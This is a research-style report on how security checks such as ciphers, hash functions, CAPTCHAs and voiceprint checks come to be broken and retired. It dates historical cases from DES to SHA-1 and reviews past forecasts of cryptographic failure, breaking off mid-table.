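# Forecasting when AI will break security checks already in use

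## What does it mean for a deployed security check to be broken?

Computer systems use security checks to decide whom to let in, which messages to trust and which visitors are people. A browser verifies a digital signature before it trusts a website. A bank's telephone line may use a voiceprint check, which accepts a caller whose voice matches a stored sample. Many websites show a CAPTCHA, an automated test that should be easy for people and hard for software, such as reading distorted letters. Each of these checks rests on a security assumption, a claim about what an attacker cannot do or cannot afford to do. When the claim stops being true, the check usually keeps running and accepting people, but passing it is now only weak evidence that a website, caller or visitor is genuine.

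The dates of past security failures are some guide to how long the assumptions now under pressure from AI will last. AI models can synthesise voices and faces and read distorted pictures. In 2026 the pressure extended to cryptography, when Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). To compare such cases with older ones, we need to settle what counts as a failure, because people use "broken" to describe events that can be many years apart.

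### Hard calculations and hard imitations

Encryption relies on a calculation being infeasible. Someone who intercepts a message encrypted with a 128-bit key can try every key, which takes up to 2^128 trial encryptions. At a billion billion trials a second, this would take about eleven trillion years. The security assumption is that no method is much faster than this brute-force search. Because the assumption specifies how much computation an attack needs, a mathematician can refute it on paper by describing a much faster method.

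CAPTCHAs, voiceprint checks and face checks all depend on imitation being hard. To pass a CAPTCHA, software must do what almost anyone can do. To pass a voiceprint or face check, an attacker must reproduce one particular person's voice or face. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the login rules that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes for federal agencies, points out that bodily traits are not secrets. Anyone can photograph a face, lift a fingerprint from a glass or capture an iris with a good enough camera. Unlike a password, which protects an account because other people don't know it, a face protects an account only as long as other people can't present a convincing copy of it to the camera, and nobody has a formula for how hard that is.

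The two sorts of assumption also tend to fail differently. Anthropic writes that the weaknesses found in 2026 lie in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so the security assumption was already false when the systems went live, though nobody knew. A CAPTCHA's assumption may have been true when a website adopted it and become false as software improved. Short encryption keys are a mixed case, because the calculation that breaks them stays the same but computers get cheap enough to do it. Researchers can watch success rates against CAPTCHAs climb from year to year, and there is often warning in cryptography too. Many ciphers scramble a message in repeated rounds, and cryptanalysts usually break a version with fewer rounds first, sometimes years before the full one.

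### What one in 10,000 means

Voiceprint and face checks do come with a published number, the false acceptance rate, which is the share of impostor attempts that a check wrongly accepts. This rate is easy to mistake for the equivalent of 2^128. No two recordings of a voice are identical, so the software scores how closely a new sample resembles the stored one and accepts anything above a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more strangers but also locks out more rightful owners.

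Temoshok and colleagues require a false match rate, counted per comparison, of one in 10,000 or better for every demographic group. NIST had previously asked for one in 1,000. Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance* attributes the change partly to better technology. Temoshok and colleagues also recommend that a check reject the rightful owner less than 5% of the time.

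Suppose a bank's voiceprint check meets the stricter figure, and ten thousand strangers each call once, claiming in their own voices to be the same customer. On average one gets through, and the chance that at least one does is about 63%. If a million strangers each try a different customer's account, about 100 get in.

Now one caller plays a synthetic copy of the customer's voice. The software accepts any voice that sounds enough like the stored sample, and the copy is made to sound like it. The false acceptance rate of one in 10,000 comes from tests with "zero-effort" impostors, people who make no attempt to resemble the account holder, so it would be the same whether the copy succeeded 1% or 95% of the time. Lowering the rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 made checks ten times better at keeping out such impostors, and may have helped a little against poor copies.

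The first reason Temoshok and colleagues give for limiting the use of bodily traits is that the rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks". They permit such traits only alongside a physical device the user holds, and they bar voice comparison outright.

A different measure applies to copies. A liveness check tests whether a face or voice comes from a person who is present, rather than from a recording or synthetic copy. Temoshok and colleagues require this check for faces and recommend that systems accept fewer than 7% of the copies presented in testing. That recommended limit is 700 times the one in 10,000 they require on the other measure. The measured rate also depends on which copies the testers had. If a system stopped 93% of masks and photographs in a 2025 laboratory test, its rate against forgeries that nobody could make then is unknown.

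### Four dates and two lags

A security check can be broken in a laboratory, then on a live service, then by criminals, and still be in use. A forecast needs a separate date for each of these events.

| Date | What counts | What does not count |
|---|---|---|
| First academic break | The first published result that defeats the check in a laboratory or beats its claimed strength on paper | Attacks on a deliberately weakened version; unpublished findings |
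| Practical exploit | The first public demonstration against a real deployed system at a cost an attacker could pay | Success against a laboratory copy only |
| Documented abuse | The first confirmed use by criminals or a state | Demonstrations by researchers; warnings with no confirmed case |
| Retirement | The date on which a standard, regulator or operator stops accepting the check (partial if it binds only some users) | Advice to move; announced plans |

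The exploit lag is the number of years from first academic break to practical exploit. The retirement lag is the number of years from practical exploit to retirement. If researchers publish an attack in 2010, someone demonstrates it on a live service in 2016 and operators drop the check in 2024, the exploit lag is six years and the retirement lag is eight. If the operators had dropped the check in 2014, the retirement lag would be minus two. A negative retirement lag is desirable because it means operators retired the check before the attack became practical.

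In academic cryptography, any attack that takes less work than brute force counts as a break, according to Schneier's *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis*. If brute force takes 2^128 encryptions, an attack that takes 2^110 is a break, although the imaginary machine described earlier would still need some 41 million years to carry it out. The attack may also require impossible amounts of storage or intercepted text. Schneier calls such a result a "certificational weakness", evidence that the cipher is weaker than advertised. Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* describes a well-known early example, an attack on DES, then the US government's standard cipher. It was the first published attack on the full version of DES to take fewer than 2^55 steps, the average number needed to find its 56-bit key by brute force. The attack works mainly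 when the attacker can choose the messages that the victim encrypts, which is hard to arrange.

CAPTCHAs have no advertised strength of this sort. A program that solves a puzzle one time in a hundred is good enough for a spammer who can make a million attempts, but nearly useless if the website locks users out after three. So the date of the first academic break of a CAPTCHA means little without the attack's success rate.

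The rule does not handle the weaknesses of 2026 well, because they are breaks without a published result. Anthropic and OpenAI are not publishing their methods or exact discovery timelines. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December US security agencies confirmed that discoveries by AI companies affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but without an "immediate and widespread threat". Outsiders can record only that somebody knew by 2 December 2026. Intelligence agencies may also have kept older discoveries secret, in which case the exploit lags in the public record are shorter than the actual time between discovery and use.

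People who rate software flaws draw similar distinctions. *Exploit Maturity*, a page from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the handling of software flaws, describes a scale with three levels: Unreported, Proof-of-Concept and Attacked. An earlier version had four. Its proof-of-concept level included demonstrations "not practically applicable to deployed systems", and a separate level, Functional, covered code that works in most situations. The older version is better for dating when a check was broken, because it separates laboratory successes from attacks that work in the field. Neither version includes the cost of an attack, which should be part of the record of a practical exploit because a $100,000 attack is out of reach for most petty fraudsters but affordable for an intelligence service.

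The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has a stricter model for documented abuse, a catalogue of software flaws that attackers have used. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a flaw qualifies only on reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without its owner's permission. Scanning, security research and proofs of concept do not qualify. A failed attempt does qualify, even against a decoy machine. CERT/CC's top step is looser, since a flaw can reach it when an attack toolkit exists, even if nobody has reported an attack.

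CISA's evidence rule applies fairly well to voiceprints and CAPTCHAs, but its catalogue doesn't suit them, because each entry needs a catalogue number for the flaw and a clear remedy, such as a vendor's update. A fraudster who plays a cloned voice over the phone runs no malicious code on the bank's computers, and no update makes a customer's voice harder to copy. Dates of abuse for such checks must come from scattered sources like court records and company disclosures, and those dates are probably late. Criminals don't publish their attacks, and their first use may come before the public demonstration or long after it, or may never come to light. Documented abuse is therefore left out of both lags.

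### How a single date misleads

Some academic breaks never lead to practical attacks. In August 2011 cryptanalysts published an attack on the full version of AES-128, one of the most widely used ciphers, that takes about 2^126.1 steps, roughly a quarter of the 2^128 needed for brute force. By Schneier's definition, AES-128 has therefore been broken for fifteen years. But the attack would take nearly three trillion years on the imaginary machine, and nobody has publicly turned it into an attack on a real system or is about to. Attacks that do work in practice can also go unused. CISA cautions that a public proof of concept does not show that anyone has exploited a flaw or will.

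A break can also defeat one property of a system and leave the others intact. SHA-1, a function that condenses a file into a short fingerprint, is the standard example. After a cryptanalyst found a faster way to make two files share a fingerprint, NIST judged that the attack mainly threatened digital signatures and did not seem to affect uses that involve a secret key. In 2015 NIST told federal agencies to stop signing with SHA-1 but let them keep it for those other uses. Similarly, face-check software judges whose face it is and, separately, whether a living person is in front of the camera. An attack may fool either part alone, so a date for the break of a face check is ambiguous unless it specifies which part failed.

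Retirement is the hardest of the four to assign a date to, because few authorities can withdraw a check for everyone. The NIST rules that bar voice comparison apply to federal agencies, and other organisations follow them voluntarily, so a bank can go on using voiceprints without breaching them. The rules also don't cover national security systems. Those fall to the National Security Agency, whose call in December 2026 to speed up the move to quantum-resistant encryption was aimed mainly at such systems and their contractors. SHA-1 has at least two retirement dates. Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites, stopped issuing certificates with it on 1 January 2017, while NIST's end date, as SecurityWeek reported, is 31 December 2030. The industry can look prompt or slow depending on which date is cited, so each date needs a note of whom it binds.

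Anthropic and OpenAI intend to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography (encryption and signature standards designed to resist quantum computers) in the first half of 2027. The retirement date for those systems stays blank until they finish, because 2027 is only a planned date.

### Cases that have not finished

A censored case is one whose end date is unknown because the event has not happened yet. AES-128 is censored, since its exploit lag is at least fifteen years and still growing. Leaving such cases out makes the average lag look too short. Suppose that researchers broke five checks in the laboratory in 2016, and that by 2026 practical exploits had appeared for three of them, after two, four and six years, but not for the other two. The three finished cases average four years, but the two unexploited checks have already gone ten years each, so the average for all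 five is at least 6.4 years. Leaving those two out also raises the apparent chance of an exploit within five years from two in five to two in three. Statisticians avoid the error by entering each unexploited check as "at least ten years", as medical researchers do with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. The distortion is worst for recent breaks, which matters a good deal for AI. Among checks that researchers first broke in 2024, the only ones with a finished exploit lag by the end of 2026 are those exploited within about two years.

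## How long did broken cryptography stay in use?

Cryptography has the best record of how security assumptions fail, because cryptographers publish dated attacks and standards bodies publish dated withdrawals of their standards. The record is complete or nearly so for four systems: the cipher DES, the fingerprint functions MD5 and SHA-1, and WEP, the first encryption scheme for Wi-Fi. All four stayed in use somewhere for years after researchers showed how to defeat them.

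### DES and triple DES

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) became the US government's cipher for unclassified data in 1977, and banks adopted it for electronic money transfers. It encrypts data in 64-bit blocks using a 56-bit secret key. There are 2^56 possible keys, about 72 quadrillion, and DES's security relied on the assumption that no realistic attacker had the resources to try them all.

Critics disputed this before the standard was final. Whitfield Diffie, who later co-invented public-key cryptography, saw the draft in March 1975 and thought the key was a little short. Diffie (1998), in *Foreword to Cracking DES*, recalls a first estimate of $650 million for a machine that would find a key in a week. In June 1977, he and Martin Hellman published a lower estimate of $20 million for a machine that would take about a day. Their design used a million special chips, each testing a million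 keys a second. They thought almost nobody except an organisation like the National Security Agency could afford one.

The National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, disagreed. One participant at a workshop on the draft standard put the cost nearer $200 million and expected nobody would ever build the machine, according to the meeting report NIST keeps. Others claimed the cost would fall tenfold every five years. The general view was still that the key was good enough for money transfers and company secrets. The Bureau planned for a life of about 15 years and promised a review every five. Critics replied that some data stays sensitive for longer than five years, and that DES would be very hard to change once everyone used it.

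Mathematical attacks came next. Biham and Shamir's differential cryptanalysis needs 2^47 messages that the attacker has chosen. *Standing the Test of Time* (Landau, 2000) dates it to 1990, but that year's version covered only 15 of DES's 16 rounds, and the attack on full DES followed in 1992. Mitsuru Matsui then found a method that needs 2^43 messages whose content the attacker knows but need not have chosen. Few attackers could collect that much data. Landau concludes that "faster, cheaper chips" broke DES, rather than either of these methods.

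In August 1993, Michael Wiener of Bell-Northern Research, a Canadian telecommunications laboratory, published a complete design for a DES key-search machine, including its chips, but had no plans to build it. Wiener (1993), in *Efficient DES Key Search*, calculated that a $1 million machine would find a key in 3.5 hours on average. A $100,000 machine would take 35 hours, and a $10 million machine would take 21 minutes. Development would add about $500,000 and take three people ten months. In the same year, NIST finished its third review of DES and decided that 56-bit keys would be long enough for the expected life of the standard.

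In 1997 the security company RSA offered a prize for decrypting a DES message. Volunteers pooled computers across the internet and found the key in five months. A second contest in early 1998 took 39 days. Diffie did not consider this a practical way to read other people's messages, because an attacker who borrows thousands of strangers' computers can't keep the work secret.

In July 1998, a machine built by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, won the next contest in 56 hours, testing 88 billion keys a second. EFF spent less than a year and less than $250,000 on the machine; NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, a retrospective, gives the cost as about $130,000. The 56 hours were partly lucky, because the right key turned up after about a quarter of all keys had been tested, and testing half would have taken about 4.7 days. EFF (1999) reported that the machine and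 roughly 100,000 networked computers, working together, set the next record the following January, in just under 23 hours.

The decrypted message came from a contest and no bank lost money, but banks used the same cipher, and a mid-sized company could have paid for the attack. July 1998 is therefore the date of the practical exploit. The price kept falling, and about five years later Quisquater and Standaert estimated in *Exhaustive Key Search of the DES* that $12,000 of standard chips could find a key in about three days, excluding development costs.

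DES was by then in 466 American and 281 foreign products, between a third and half of the encryption market, according to figures that EFF cited. NIST made a partial response within sixteen months. Its *Announcing Approval of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 46-3, Data Encryption Standard* (1999) told federal agencies to use DES only in old systems, since the agency could "no longer support the use of single DES for many applications". NIST did not fully withdraw DES until 19 May 2005, nearly seven years after the EFF machine. The notice in the Federal Register (2005) summarises fifteen public comments on the plan. Seven supported it, five accepted it but worried about the transition, and three opposed it because of the money that they and others had already invested in DES.

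Diffie predicted in 1998 that people would go on using DES for decades. Private users were free to keep using it, and some did. Microsoft turned DES off by default in Kerberos, the Windows login system, from Windows 7 onwards, but administrators could turn it back on. Khare (2025), in *Removal of DES in Kerberos for Windows Server and Client*, announced that updates from 9 September 2025 would remove it from the newest versions of Windows. Microsoft confirmed the removal in January 2026, but older versions still include DES.

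Triple DES, the stopgap, lasted almost as long. It applies DES three times with two or three different keys, which makes key search infeasible, and it suited organisations that already owned DES equipment. NIST's retrospective cites a 1999 estimate that a cipher of this strength should be secure until about 2050.

The key held, but the 64-bit block size that triple DES inherited from DES was too small. After about 2^32 blocks (34 gigabytes), two encrypted blocks will probably match, and the match reveals something about the original data. Karthikeyan Bhargavan and Gaëtan Leurent demonstrated the problem in 2016 against real protocols, including the one that secures web pages. In its *Update to Current Use and Deprecation of TDEA* (2017), NIST accepted that this was a serious vulnerability and proposed cutting the amount of data allowed under one set of keys from 2^32 blocks to 2^20, or about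 eight megabytes.

According to NIST (2023), US agencies could use triple DES to protect new data until 31 December 2023. They may still use it to decrypt data they encrypted earlier. The technical specification, *Recommendation for the Triple Data Encryption Algorithm (TDEA) Block Cipher* (Barker and Mouha, 2017), lapsed on 1 January 2024. The US government therefore stopped approving new encryption with any form of DES 25 and a half years after a charity built a machine to break DES.

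### Fingerprints and collisions

MD5 and SHA-1 are hash functions, which turn a file into a short fingerprint called a hash. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash. MD5 hashes are 128 bits long and SHA-1 hashes 160.

*The Tricky Cryptographic Hash Function* (Garfinkel, 2020) lists the properties that a good hash function needs. Given a hash, nobody should be able to find a file that produces it (pre-image resistance). Given a file, nobody should be able to find a different file with the same hash (second pre-image resistance). And nobody should be able to find any two different files that share a hash, which is called a collision.

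Collisions are by far the easiest of these to find by brute force, because any two files with the same hash will do, and n files form about n²/2 pairs. For a 128-bit hash, an attacker needs about 2^64 attempts to find a collision, compared with about 2^128 to match a particular hash.

Collisions are dangerous for digital signatures because signature software signs the hash of a document instead of the whole document. If an attacker can prepare a harmless file and a harmful one with the same hash, a signature on the harmless file is also valid for the harmful one.

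### MD5

Ronald Rivest of MIT designed MD5 in 1991 and published it in April 1992. It spread quickly through internet software, including the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites.

The first attacks on MD5 were partial. In 1993 Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers found a kind of collision in MD5's central component, but only when that component started from two different internal states, which never happens in normal use. In 1996 Hans Dobbertin found a collision from a single starting state, though not the one MD5 uses. RSA's research laboratory advised against using MD5 in new products that needed collision resistance, but few existing users stopped using it.

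In August 2004, at a conference in Santa Barbara, Xiaoyun Wang and three colleagues announced collisions in the full MD5 function and in MD4, RIPEMD and HAVAL-128. Aurora's *Lifetimes of popular cryptographic hashes* charts each function's status by year, from "considered strong" through "weakened" to "collision found". For the three widely used functions that had survived until then, a footnote attributes the collisions to Wang's team.

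In *Cryptanalysis of MD5 and SHA*, Schneier (2004) wrote that the results "aren't cause for alarm" and that nobody would be forging signatures with them any time soon, but that users should start moving to stronger functions. His forecast about forgery held for about four years.

On 30 December 2008 Alexander Sotirov, Marc Stevens and colleagues showed that MD5 collisions could compromise a working system. They bought an ordinary website certificate from a commercial certificate authority that still signed with MD5. They had designed it to collide with a second certificate, so the authority's signature was valid on both. The second certificate made them a certificate authority, and every major browser would have trusted any website certificate they issued. The computing took a day or two on about 200 games consoles. They gave the forged certificate an expiry date in the past so that nobody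 could misuse it.

About 9,000 of the 30,000 website certificates the team collected had MD5 signatures, and nearly all of those 9,000 came from one brand, RapidSSL. Its owner, VeriSign, stopped using MD5 for new RapidSSL certificates within hours.

Microsoft published a security advisory about the research on the same day, but one of its services, which issued licences for remote-desktop software, kept signing with MD5. In May 2012 researchers discovered Flame, an espionage program that had infected computers mainly in the Middle East. It spread partly by posing as a genuine Windows update, using a certificate forged through an MD5 collision and dated February 2010. Stevens found that the collision method differed from the published ones, which suggests that Flame's makers employed skilled cryptanalysts of their own. The forgery is the first documented abuse of MD5's weakness, and its date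 is only fourteen months after the public demonstration.

Browsers retired MD5 slowly. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, set 30 June 2011 as its cut-off for MD5 certificates. Microsoft began to block them automatically across Windows only in February 2014, more than five years after the forged certificate authority and nearly two years after Flame was discovered. Outside certificates, MD5 never fully went out of use. In 2020, Garfinkel found that Amazon's storage service used it to check uploaded files and that police investigators' software used it to search seized computers for known files.

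### SHA-1

The National Security Agency designed SHA-1, and NIST made it a federal standard in 1995. It replaced an earlier version, now called SHA-0, in which the NSA had found a weakness that it refused to describe. By 2004, SHA-1 was the most widely used hash function. After the Santa Barbara conference, NIST (2004) told users that the new results did not cast doubt on SHA-1's security, and that NIST already planned to phase it out by 2010 because computers were getting faster.

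Six months later, in February 2005, Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced an attack on full SHA-1. It needed about 2^69 steps to find a collision, compared with 2^80 for brute force, making it about two thousand times faster. In 2005, 2^69 steps was too much computation for a demonstration, so the attack remained theoretical for twelve years. According to a widely cited 2012 forecast, organised crime would be able to afford a collision by 2018.

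Aurora's page has a satirical table of how people react at each stage of a hash function's decline. After a serious weakness appears, experts consider a full break inevitable, while amateurs point out that nobody has found an actual collision. SHA-1 was at this stage from 2005 to 2017.

Browser makers began phasing out SHA-1 certificates before the collision. Google announced in 2014 that Chrome would start to mark down websites that used them, and Chrome stopped accepting them in late January 2017. Firefox completed the same change in February, and Microsoft's browsers followed in May.

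On 23 February 2017, researchers from Google and CWI, a Dutch research institute, published two PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. According to Garfinkel, each file is 422,435 bytes long, they differ in 62 bytes, and one has a blue banner where the other has a red one. Aurora puts the computing effort at 6,500 years on a single ordinary processor and 110 years on a single graphics processor. The more expensive phase would have cost about $110,000 at the cheapest rates for rented computers. Within a day or so, a developer added both files to the code archive of WebKit, the software behind Apple's browser, and accidentally disrupted the archive because its SHA-1 checks could not tell the files apart.

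Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin went further in January 2020 with a chosen-prefix collision, in which the attacker picks two different meaningful beginnings and then makes the hashes match, as in the forged MD5 authority. A plain collision gives the attacker little control over what the two files contain. They used theirs to make two encryption keys in different people's names, such that a signature certifying one was also valid for the other. They spent about $75,000 on rented graphics processors and estimated that a repeat would cost $45,000.

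NIST now plans for federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 by 31 December 2030, twenty years later than it planned in 2004. Part of the delay, though, covers uses with a secret key, which collisions don't seem to affect.

### WEP

Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP) was part of the first Wi-Fi standard, released in 1997. Radio signals go through walls, and WEP was supposed to make a wireless network as private as a wired one. Every device on the network shares one secret key, usually 40 or 104 bits long.

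WEP was broken after four years, even though a 104-bit key has 2^48, or 281 trillion, times as many possibilities as a DES key. Its designers had been careless in how they combined the key with RC4, a popular cipher. Early in 2001, Nikita Borisov, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner described several ways to read or alter WEP traffic. That August, Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir published a method for recovering the key itself from intercepted traffic. The time this method takes grows only in proportion to the key's length, so a longer key helped little.

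Within weeks, Adam Stubblefield, John Ioannidis and Aviel Rubin used ordinary equipment to recover the key of a working network, and free programs that did the same were on the internet before the end of the month. The attacks got faster, and by 2007 three researchers at Darmstadt could recover a 104-bit key in under a minute.

The industry introduced two replacements for WEP, WPA in 2003 and the stronger WPA2 in 2004, but shops were slow to install them. TJX, the American owner of the clothing chains T.J. Maxx and Marshalls, was still using WEP in July 2005, when thieves got into its systems. US prosecutors later traced the entry to wireless networks at two Marshalls stores in Miami. TJX noticed the theft in December 2006 and told the public the following month. It counted at least 45.7 million stolen payment-card numbers, while banks that sued it put the figure at about 94 million. After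 investigating the theft of Canadian customers' data, Canada's privacy commissioner found that TJX had taken too long to move to stronger encryption.

In October 2008 the payment-card industry, which can set conditions for any shop that wants to accept cards, revised its security rules to bar new WEP installations after 31 March 2009 and all remaining ones after 30 June 2010. By the second deadline, the free programs for breaking WEP had been available for almost nine years.

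### The dates side by side

| System | First academic break | Practical exploit | Exploit lag (years) | Documented abuse | Retirement, and whom it binds | Retirement lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 1992 | July 1998 | 6 | No well-documented case | May 2005, US federal agencies | 7 |
| MD5 | August 2004 | December 2008 | 4 | Flame, discovered 2012 | February 2014, certificates on Windows | 5 |
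| SHA-1 | February 2005 | February 2017 | 12 | No well-documented case | January 2017, certificates in Chrome | −0.1 |
| | | | | | Not yet for all federal uses (planned for the end of 2030) | More than 9, censored |
| WEP | 2001 | August 2001 | Less than 1 | TJX, from 2005 | June 2010, shops that accept cards | 9 |

The exploit lags range from a few months to twelve years, and several would change considerably with a different starting date. The clearest case is MD5, whose lag is four years if counted from the 2004 collisions, more than twelve if counted from Dobbertin's 1996 result, and more than fifteen if counted from the 1993 result.

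The table dates the break of MD5 to 2004 because the earlier attacks worked only on a component under artificial conditions, and attacks on a weakened version don't count as a first academic break. Still, a cautious engineer could have acted on the 1996 result, and those who followed the advice of RSA's laboratory were twelve years ahead of the forgers. A partial collision can also give much less warning. In October 2015 Stevens and two colleagues published a comparable partial collision for SHA-1, and the full collision followed sixteen months later. For MD5, the full collision came eight years after Dobbertin's partial collision and eleven years after the first one.

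DES was broken mathematically in 1992, but the machine that cracked it in 1998 simply tried keys, so the six years between them do not measure how long it took to turn a theory into an attack. It would make more sense to start from Diffie and Hellman's 1977 machine design, which gives a lag of 21 years, or from Wiener's 1993 design, which gives five. Neither design beats the cipher's claimed strength, though, since both assume a search of the full 2^56 keys and estimate what the machine would cost.

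SHA-1 is the only case with a negative retirement lag. Browser makers retired it about four weeks before it was broken, after twelve years' notice. WEP users had almost no notice, and WEP's nine-year lag understates how long people used it, because the card industry's ban did not apply to homes or offices.

All four systems eventually had a working attack, which is partly why their histories are well known. Averaging their exploit lags would therefore underestimate the lag for ciphers in general, because it leaves out censored cases such as AES-128, which has no working attack yet.

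### Collisions came, reversals mostly did not

A break in one security property of a hash function has been a poor predictor of breaks in its other properties. Zooko Wilcox, a cryptographic engineer, compiled the evidence up to February 2017 in Electric Coin Company's *Lessons From The History Of Attacks On Secure Hash Functions*. The survey rates 21 functions separately for collisions and for the two kinds of pre-image attack, which work backwards from a hash. It leaves out attacks on weakened versions and attacks with absurd requirements.

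Of the twelve functions published before 2000, the survey rates nine as unsafe against collisions and two as doubtful, leaving only Tiger as safe. It rates only Snefru, published in 1990 and one of the oldest, as unsafe against pre-image attacks. For MD5, the best collision attack in the survey takes about 2^24 steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds, while the best pre-image attack takes 2^123 and needs so much memory that Wilcox does not count it as an improvement on brute force. Three years later, Garfinkel still knew of no public attack that could find a file to match a given MD5 hash.

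A 2004 prediction that MD5 would soon fail at everything would have been wrong. An investigator who uses MD5 to look for a known file on a suspect's laptop runs little risk of a false match. Even so, Garfinkel avoids MD5 for such work, because explaining why it is acceptable takes more time than using something else.

However, engineers have wrongly relied on this distinction to justify keeping broken cryptography in use. According to Wilcox, VeriSign's engineers believed that collisions alone could not threaten their certificates until the forged certificate authority proved them wrong in December 2008. The developers of git, a widely used system for storing program code, held a similar belief about SHA-1 in 2017, and Wilcox points out that nobody had written a proof. In both cases cryptanalysts had been clear about which property was broken, but the engineers misjudged whether their own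 system depended on it.

The survey includes nine functions published from 2000 onwards, and none had suffered a collision attack. Wilcox suggests that designers may have learned how to prevent such attacks between 1996 and 2000, but allows that the attacks may only have paused. Some cryptographers prefer not to rely on collision resistance. SPHINCS, a signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, has a proof that forging a signature would require finding a second pre-image, so a collision attack on its hash function would not compromise it. NIST adopted a descendant of SPHINCS as a post-quantum standard in August 2024.

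## How accurate were forecasts of when cryptography would fail?

Several cryptographers published estimates of how long a system would last, or what it would cost to break, years before anyone broke it. Most of these estimates multiply the number of computing steps an attack needs by the price of each step. Forecasts of the two quantities have been wrong in different ways.

### Forty quadrillion years

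Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented RSA, a public-key system, in 1977. Anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt it. The published key contains a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can work out the primes, a calculation called factoring, can read the messages, so RSA's security depends on the assumption that factoring such a number is infeasible.

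In August 1977 Martin Gardner introduced RSA to the readers of *Scientific American*. His column included a message encrypted with a 129-digit number, now known as RSA-129, and RSA's inventors offered $100 to the first person to decrypt it. Rivest, one of the inventors, estimated that factoring a 125-digit number would take 40 quadrillion years with the best known method on the fastest computers of the day.

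In April 1994, 17 years after the RSA-129 challenge was published, Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland announced the number's two prime factors. About 600 volunteers had lent them some 1,600 computers for eight months. The factors let them decrypt the challenge message, which read "The magic words are squeamish ossifrage".

Faster computers explain only a small part of the error. The team estimated its work at about 5,000 MIPS-years. A MIPS-year is a year of computing at a million instructions a second, roughly the speed of a good minicomputer in 1977, so one such machine would have needed about 5,000 years with the 1994 method. That method cut the time from 40 quadrillion years to 5,000 by reducing the number of steps by a factor of eight trillion. Using 7,500 times more computing power then cut it to eight months.

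So the wrong input was the number of steps, and most of that error was already there in 1977. The inventors' paper, published in February 1978, cited a faster method by Richard Schroeppel. They calculated that, at a million steps a second, it would factor a 100-digit number in 74 years and a 200-digit number in 3.8 billion years. Their formula gives about 19,000 years for RSA-129. The rest of the reduction in steps came from the quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance devised in 1981.

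### Key sizes by formula

Forecasts are easier when the attacker can only try every key, because the number of steps is then fixed. In January 1996 Matt Blaze, Whitfield Diffie, Ronald Rivest, Bruce Schneier, Michael Wiener and two other specialists recommended keys of at least 90 bits for data that had to stay secret for the next 20 years. Volunteers found a 64-bit key in July 2002 after almost five years, and nobody had publicly searched all the possible 90-bit keys by 2016. The recommended minimum was not too low, though it may have been more cautious than necessary.

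Arjen Lenstra, of the RSA-129 team, and Eric Verheul tried to do the same for RSA in *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes* (1999). They began from a judgement that DES had been adequate for commercial use until 1982, when breaking it would have taken about 500,000 MIPS-years. They then assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years. In year y, therefore, a computation is out of reach if it takes more than

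500,000 × 2^((y − 1982)/1.5) × 2^((y − 1982)/10) MIPS-years.

For 2002 this comes to about 20 billion MIPS-years. For RSA they also assumed that better mathematics would halve the work of factoring every 18 months. On these figures, a 1,024-bit RSA key would be adequate until 2002 and a 2,048-bit key until about 2022.

"Adequate" here means as safe as DES was in 1982, so the formula does not give the year of a break. DES lasted 15 years past its last adequate year, until volunteers found a key in 1997. If Lenstra and Verheul had the growth rates right, RSA numbers of different sizes should be factored roughly the same number of years after their last adequate years.

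| RSA number | Last adequate year, by the formula | First public factorisation | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | About 1986 | August 1999 | 13 |
| 768 bits | About 1994 | December 2009 | 15 |
| 829 bits | About 1996 | February 2020 | 24 |
| 1,024 bits | 2002 | None by the end of 2020 | More than 18, censored |

The growing delay means public factoring progressed more slowly than the formula assumed. All three factorisations used the number field sieve, which dates from around 1990. Researchers refined it, but by 2020 nobody had published anything fundamentally faster for ordinary computers. Academic teams also didn't double their budgets on schedule.

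In 2010, Thorsten Kleinjung and colleagues, who had factored the 768-bit number, were confident that an academic effort like theirs would not factor a 1,024-bit number within five years, barring something dramatic. Optimistically, they thought it might be possible within ten. They were right about the five years, and the ten years also passed without a public factorisation. NIST stopped approving new 1,024-bit RSA signatures at the end of 2013, so federal agencies gave up that key size before anyone had publicly factored a number that long.

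The same formula did much worse on hash functions. A hash needs twice as many bits as a key for the same strength, so SHA-1's 160 bits should have been adequate until about 2013. The attack published in a single 2005 paper needed only 2^69 steps, which the formula rated as adequate only until 1999, 14 years earlier than expected. Lenstra and Verheul allowed for steady improvement in factoring, but they had no way to predict when a sudden advance like this one would happen.

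### The price of a SHA-1 collision

In 2012, Jesse Walker of Intel, who helped design the newer hash function Skein, forecast that a SHA-1 collision would be within reach of organised crime by 2018. Schneier reprinted Walker's arithmetic in *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?* so that more people would see it.

Walker started with an attack by Marc Stevens that needed about 2^60 SHA-1 operations. At 2^14 processor cycles per operation, a collision would take 2^74 cycles. A typical server had four processors with eight cores each and could supply about 2^61 cycles a year, so the attack would take 2^13, or 8,192, server-years. Amazon rented servers for about four cents an hour, or $350 a year, which put the total cost at about $2.77 million.

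Walker then assumed that servers would double in power every 18 months while rents stayed the same, so the price of a collision would fall by three quarters every three years. He projected a price of about $700,000 in 2015, $173,000 in 2018 (within the budget of organised crime) and $43,000 in 2021 (within the budget of a university research project).

| Date | Walker's forecast | Later figure |
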